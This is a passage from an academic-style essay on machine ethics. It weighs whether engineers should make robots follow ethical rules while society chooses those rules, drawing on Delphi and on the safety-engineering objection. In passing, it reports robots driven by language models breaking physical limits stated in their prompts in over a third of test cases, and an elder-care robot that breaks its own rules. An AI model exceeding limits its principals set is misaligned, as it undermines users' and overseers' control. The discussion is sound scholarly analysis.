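Some researchers see the gap as a proper division of labour. Charisi and colleagues treat the choice of a moral theory as primarily a question for moral philosophy. In their view, the engineering question is how to make sure a machine does the right thing once society has decided what that is.

There is a good case for engineers working on compliance before the rules are chosen. They have no special authority over other people's values, and the builders of speed limiters for lorries do not need to set the speed limit. It would be odd to criticise engineers for finishing first if their methods work with any code, because society can then choose the code later.

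However, engineers don't receive respect for autonomy as a number, the way they receive a speed limit. Charisi and colleagues themselves say that general prescriptions may be enough for people but machines need algorithms, so ethicists and engineers have to work closely together. They give the example of a program that is unsure whether it is ethical to kill people or to bake them a cake. The answer is obvious to any person, so this is not a problem for moral philosophers, but somebody has to work out which obvious judgements a machine needs.

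According to Calinescu and colleagues, when people without technical training lack a common language with engineers, they propose requirements that no robot can meet, and the engineers overlook subtleties in the requirements they receive. The division of labour therefore sensibly limits engineers' authority, but it does not produce the rules.

Winfield and colleagues suggest that, ideally, a panel of users, ethicists, lawyers and representatives of civil society would scrutinise the rules of any robot that reasons about ethics. People, perhaps the same panel, would then review every ethical decision the robot made during a probationary period. This would let people outside the engineering team judge the rules by their results.

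### Whether the tasks can be separated

Another objection is that compliance and rule selection depend on each other too closely to compare. In the process Calinescu and colleagues propose, a failure at one stage can send the designers back to an earlier one. A robot's abilities and rules also affect each other. A camera raises privacy questions, and a duty to help an unwell patient requires some way to contact staff.

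Some robots further blur the distinction between following rules and choosing them. Zhong and colleagues describe an elder-care robot by Ramanayake and Nallur that can temporarily break its rules in certain circumstances, using past cases and expert knowledge. The robot therefore partly selects its own rules while it runs, and people have to decide whether an exception was a good one to judge whether the robot behaved correctly.

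Even so, they can ask separately whether this robot breaks a rule only when its procedure for exceptions allows it to, and whether that procedure allows the right exceptions. Similarly, an engineer can correct the ALMI robot's late emergency call without changing the fall rule.

The objection is more convincing when applied to how progress is credited. Checking the smart home's program exposed a fault in its ethical principle, so a verification tool improved the choice of rules. Counting every such tool as progress in compliance makes the gap between compliance and rule selection look wider than it is.

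### Whether language models reverse the gap

With robots run by language models, compliance may now lag behind rule selection. Anyone can write "respect the user's privacy" in a prompt without learning logic or programming, but it is much harder to guarantee that the robot will obey. In one test, even the best model broke physical limits stated in its prompt in more than a third of cases.

The point about enforcement is well supported, but being able to write a rule is different from having good reasons to choose it. Delphi, a model trained on a large collection of people's moral judgements, illustrates the difference. It gives verdicts on a wide variety of everyday situations, and Zhong and colleagues report that it matched human judgements with high accuracy. They also describe criticism from Talat and colleagues, who argued that a model of how people judge should not be used to determine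 how they ought to judge, and that automating such decisions inhibits debate. Members of the public found that they could get different answers by rewording a question.

Delphi could produce any number of moral verdicts, but these could not settle whose judgements should count. Language models may still give more modest help with rule selection, because a care home resident can read and object to a rule in plain English but would have trouble with a formula in temporal logic.

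### Safety engineering instead of ethical rules

Van Wynsberghe and Robbins reject the goal behind both compliance and rule selection, arguing that robots need safety engineering rather than ethical rules. Winfield and colleagues report a similar objection to the existing demonstrations, that the robots are merely "safety plus" machines. A robot that keeps someone from falling into a hole does the same job as a guard rail. Safety engineers already have methods for preventing such accidents, and calling the robot ethical might lead people to trust its judgement too much.

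Winfield and colleagues reply with the example of a child who is about to walk into a hole in the pavement while looking at her phone. Stopping her keeps her safe, but most bystanders would also see it as the act of a good person, because it expresses care for her. A robot has no intentions of its own, but it puts its designers' good intentions into practice. This reply is not enough, because a guard rail also puts its designer's good intentions into practice.

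The same researchers also quote a moral philosopher's more limited defence of the robot in the hole experiments. The philosopher argues that any plausible moral theory gives some weight to consequences, so the robot can attend to one kind of moral consideration even if it cannot choose the right action overall. This describes the robot fairly but does not show that safety engineering would have left anything out.

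A better reply is that safety sometimes conflicts with other things people value. If the only aim were to prevent injury, the ALMI robot should call for help after every fall. The fall rule lets a responsive user refuse for a minute, which allows some physical risk for the sake of her autonomy. Safety engineers could make her right to refuse a requirement, and the robot would behave the same way. But they would have to decide how much risk to accept, and they couldn't decide that from injury statistics alone.

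The safety argument is stronger against robots that work out for themselves what is right. Winfield and colleagues accept that it is unclear whether anyone should build them. They cite four risks identified by Cave and colleagues:

- The machines could fail, or somebody could turn them into unethical ones.
- They could push aside other systems of values.
- People might create machines whose own interests matter morally.
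- People might become less capable of making moral decisions themselves.

A robot with a few fixed rules avoids some of these dangers because it does not form its own moral views. But it can still impose its designers' values on a user who does not share them, and calling the fall rule a safety requirement would not change that.
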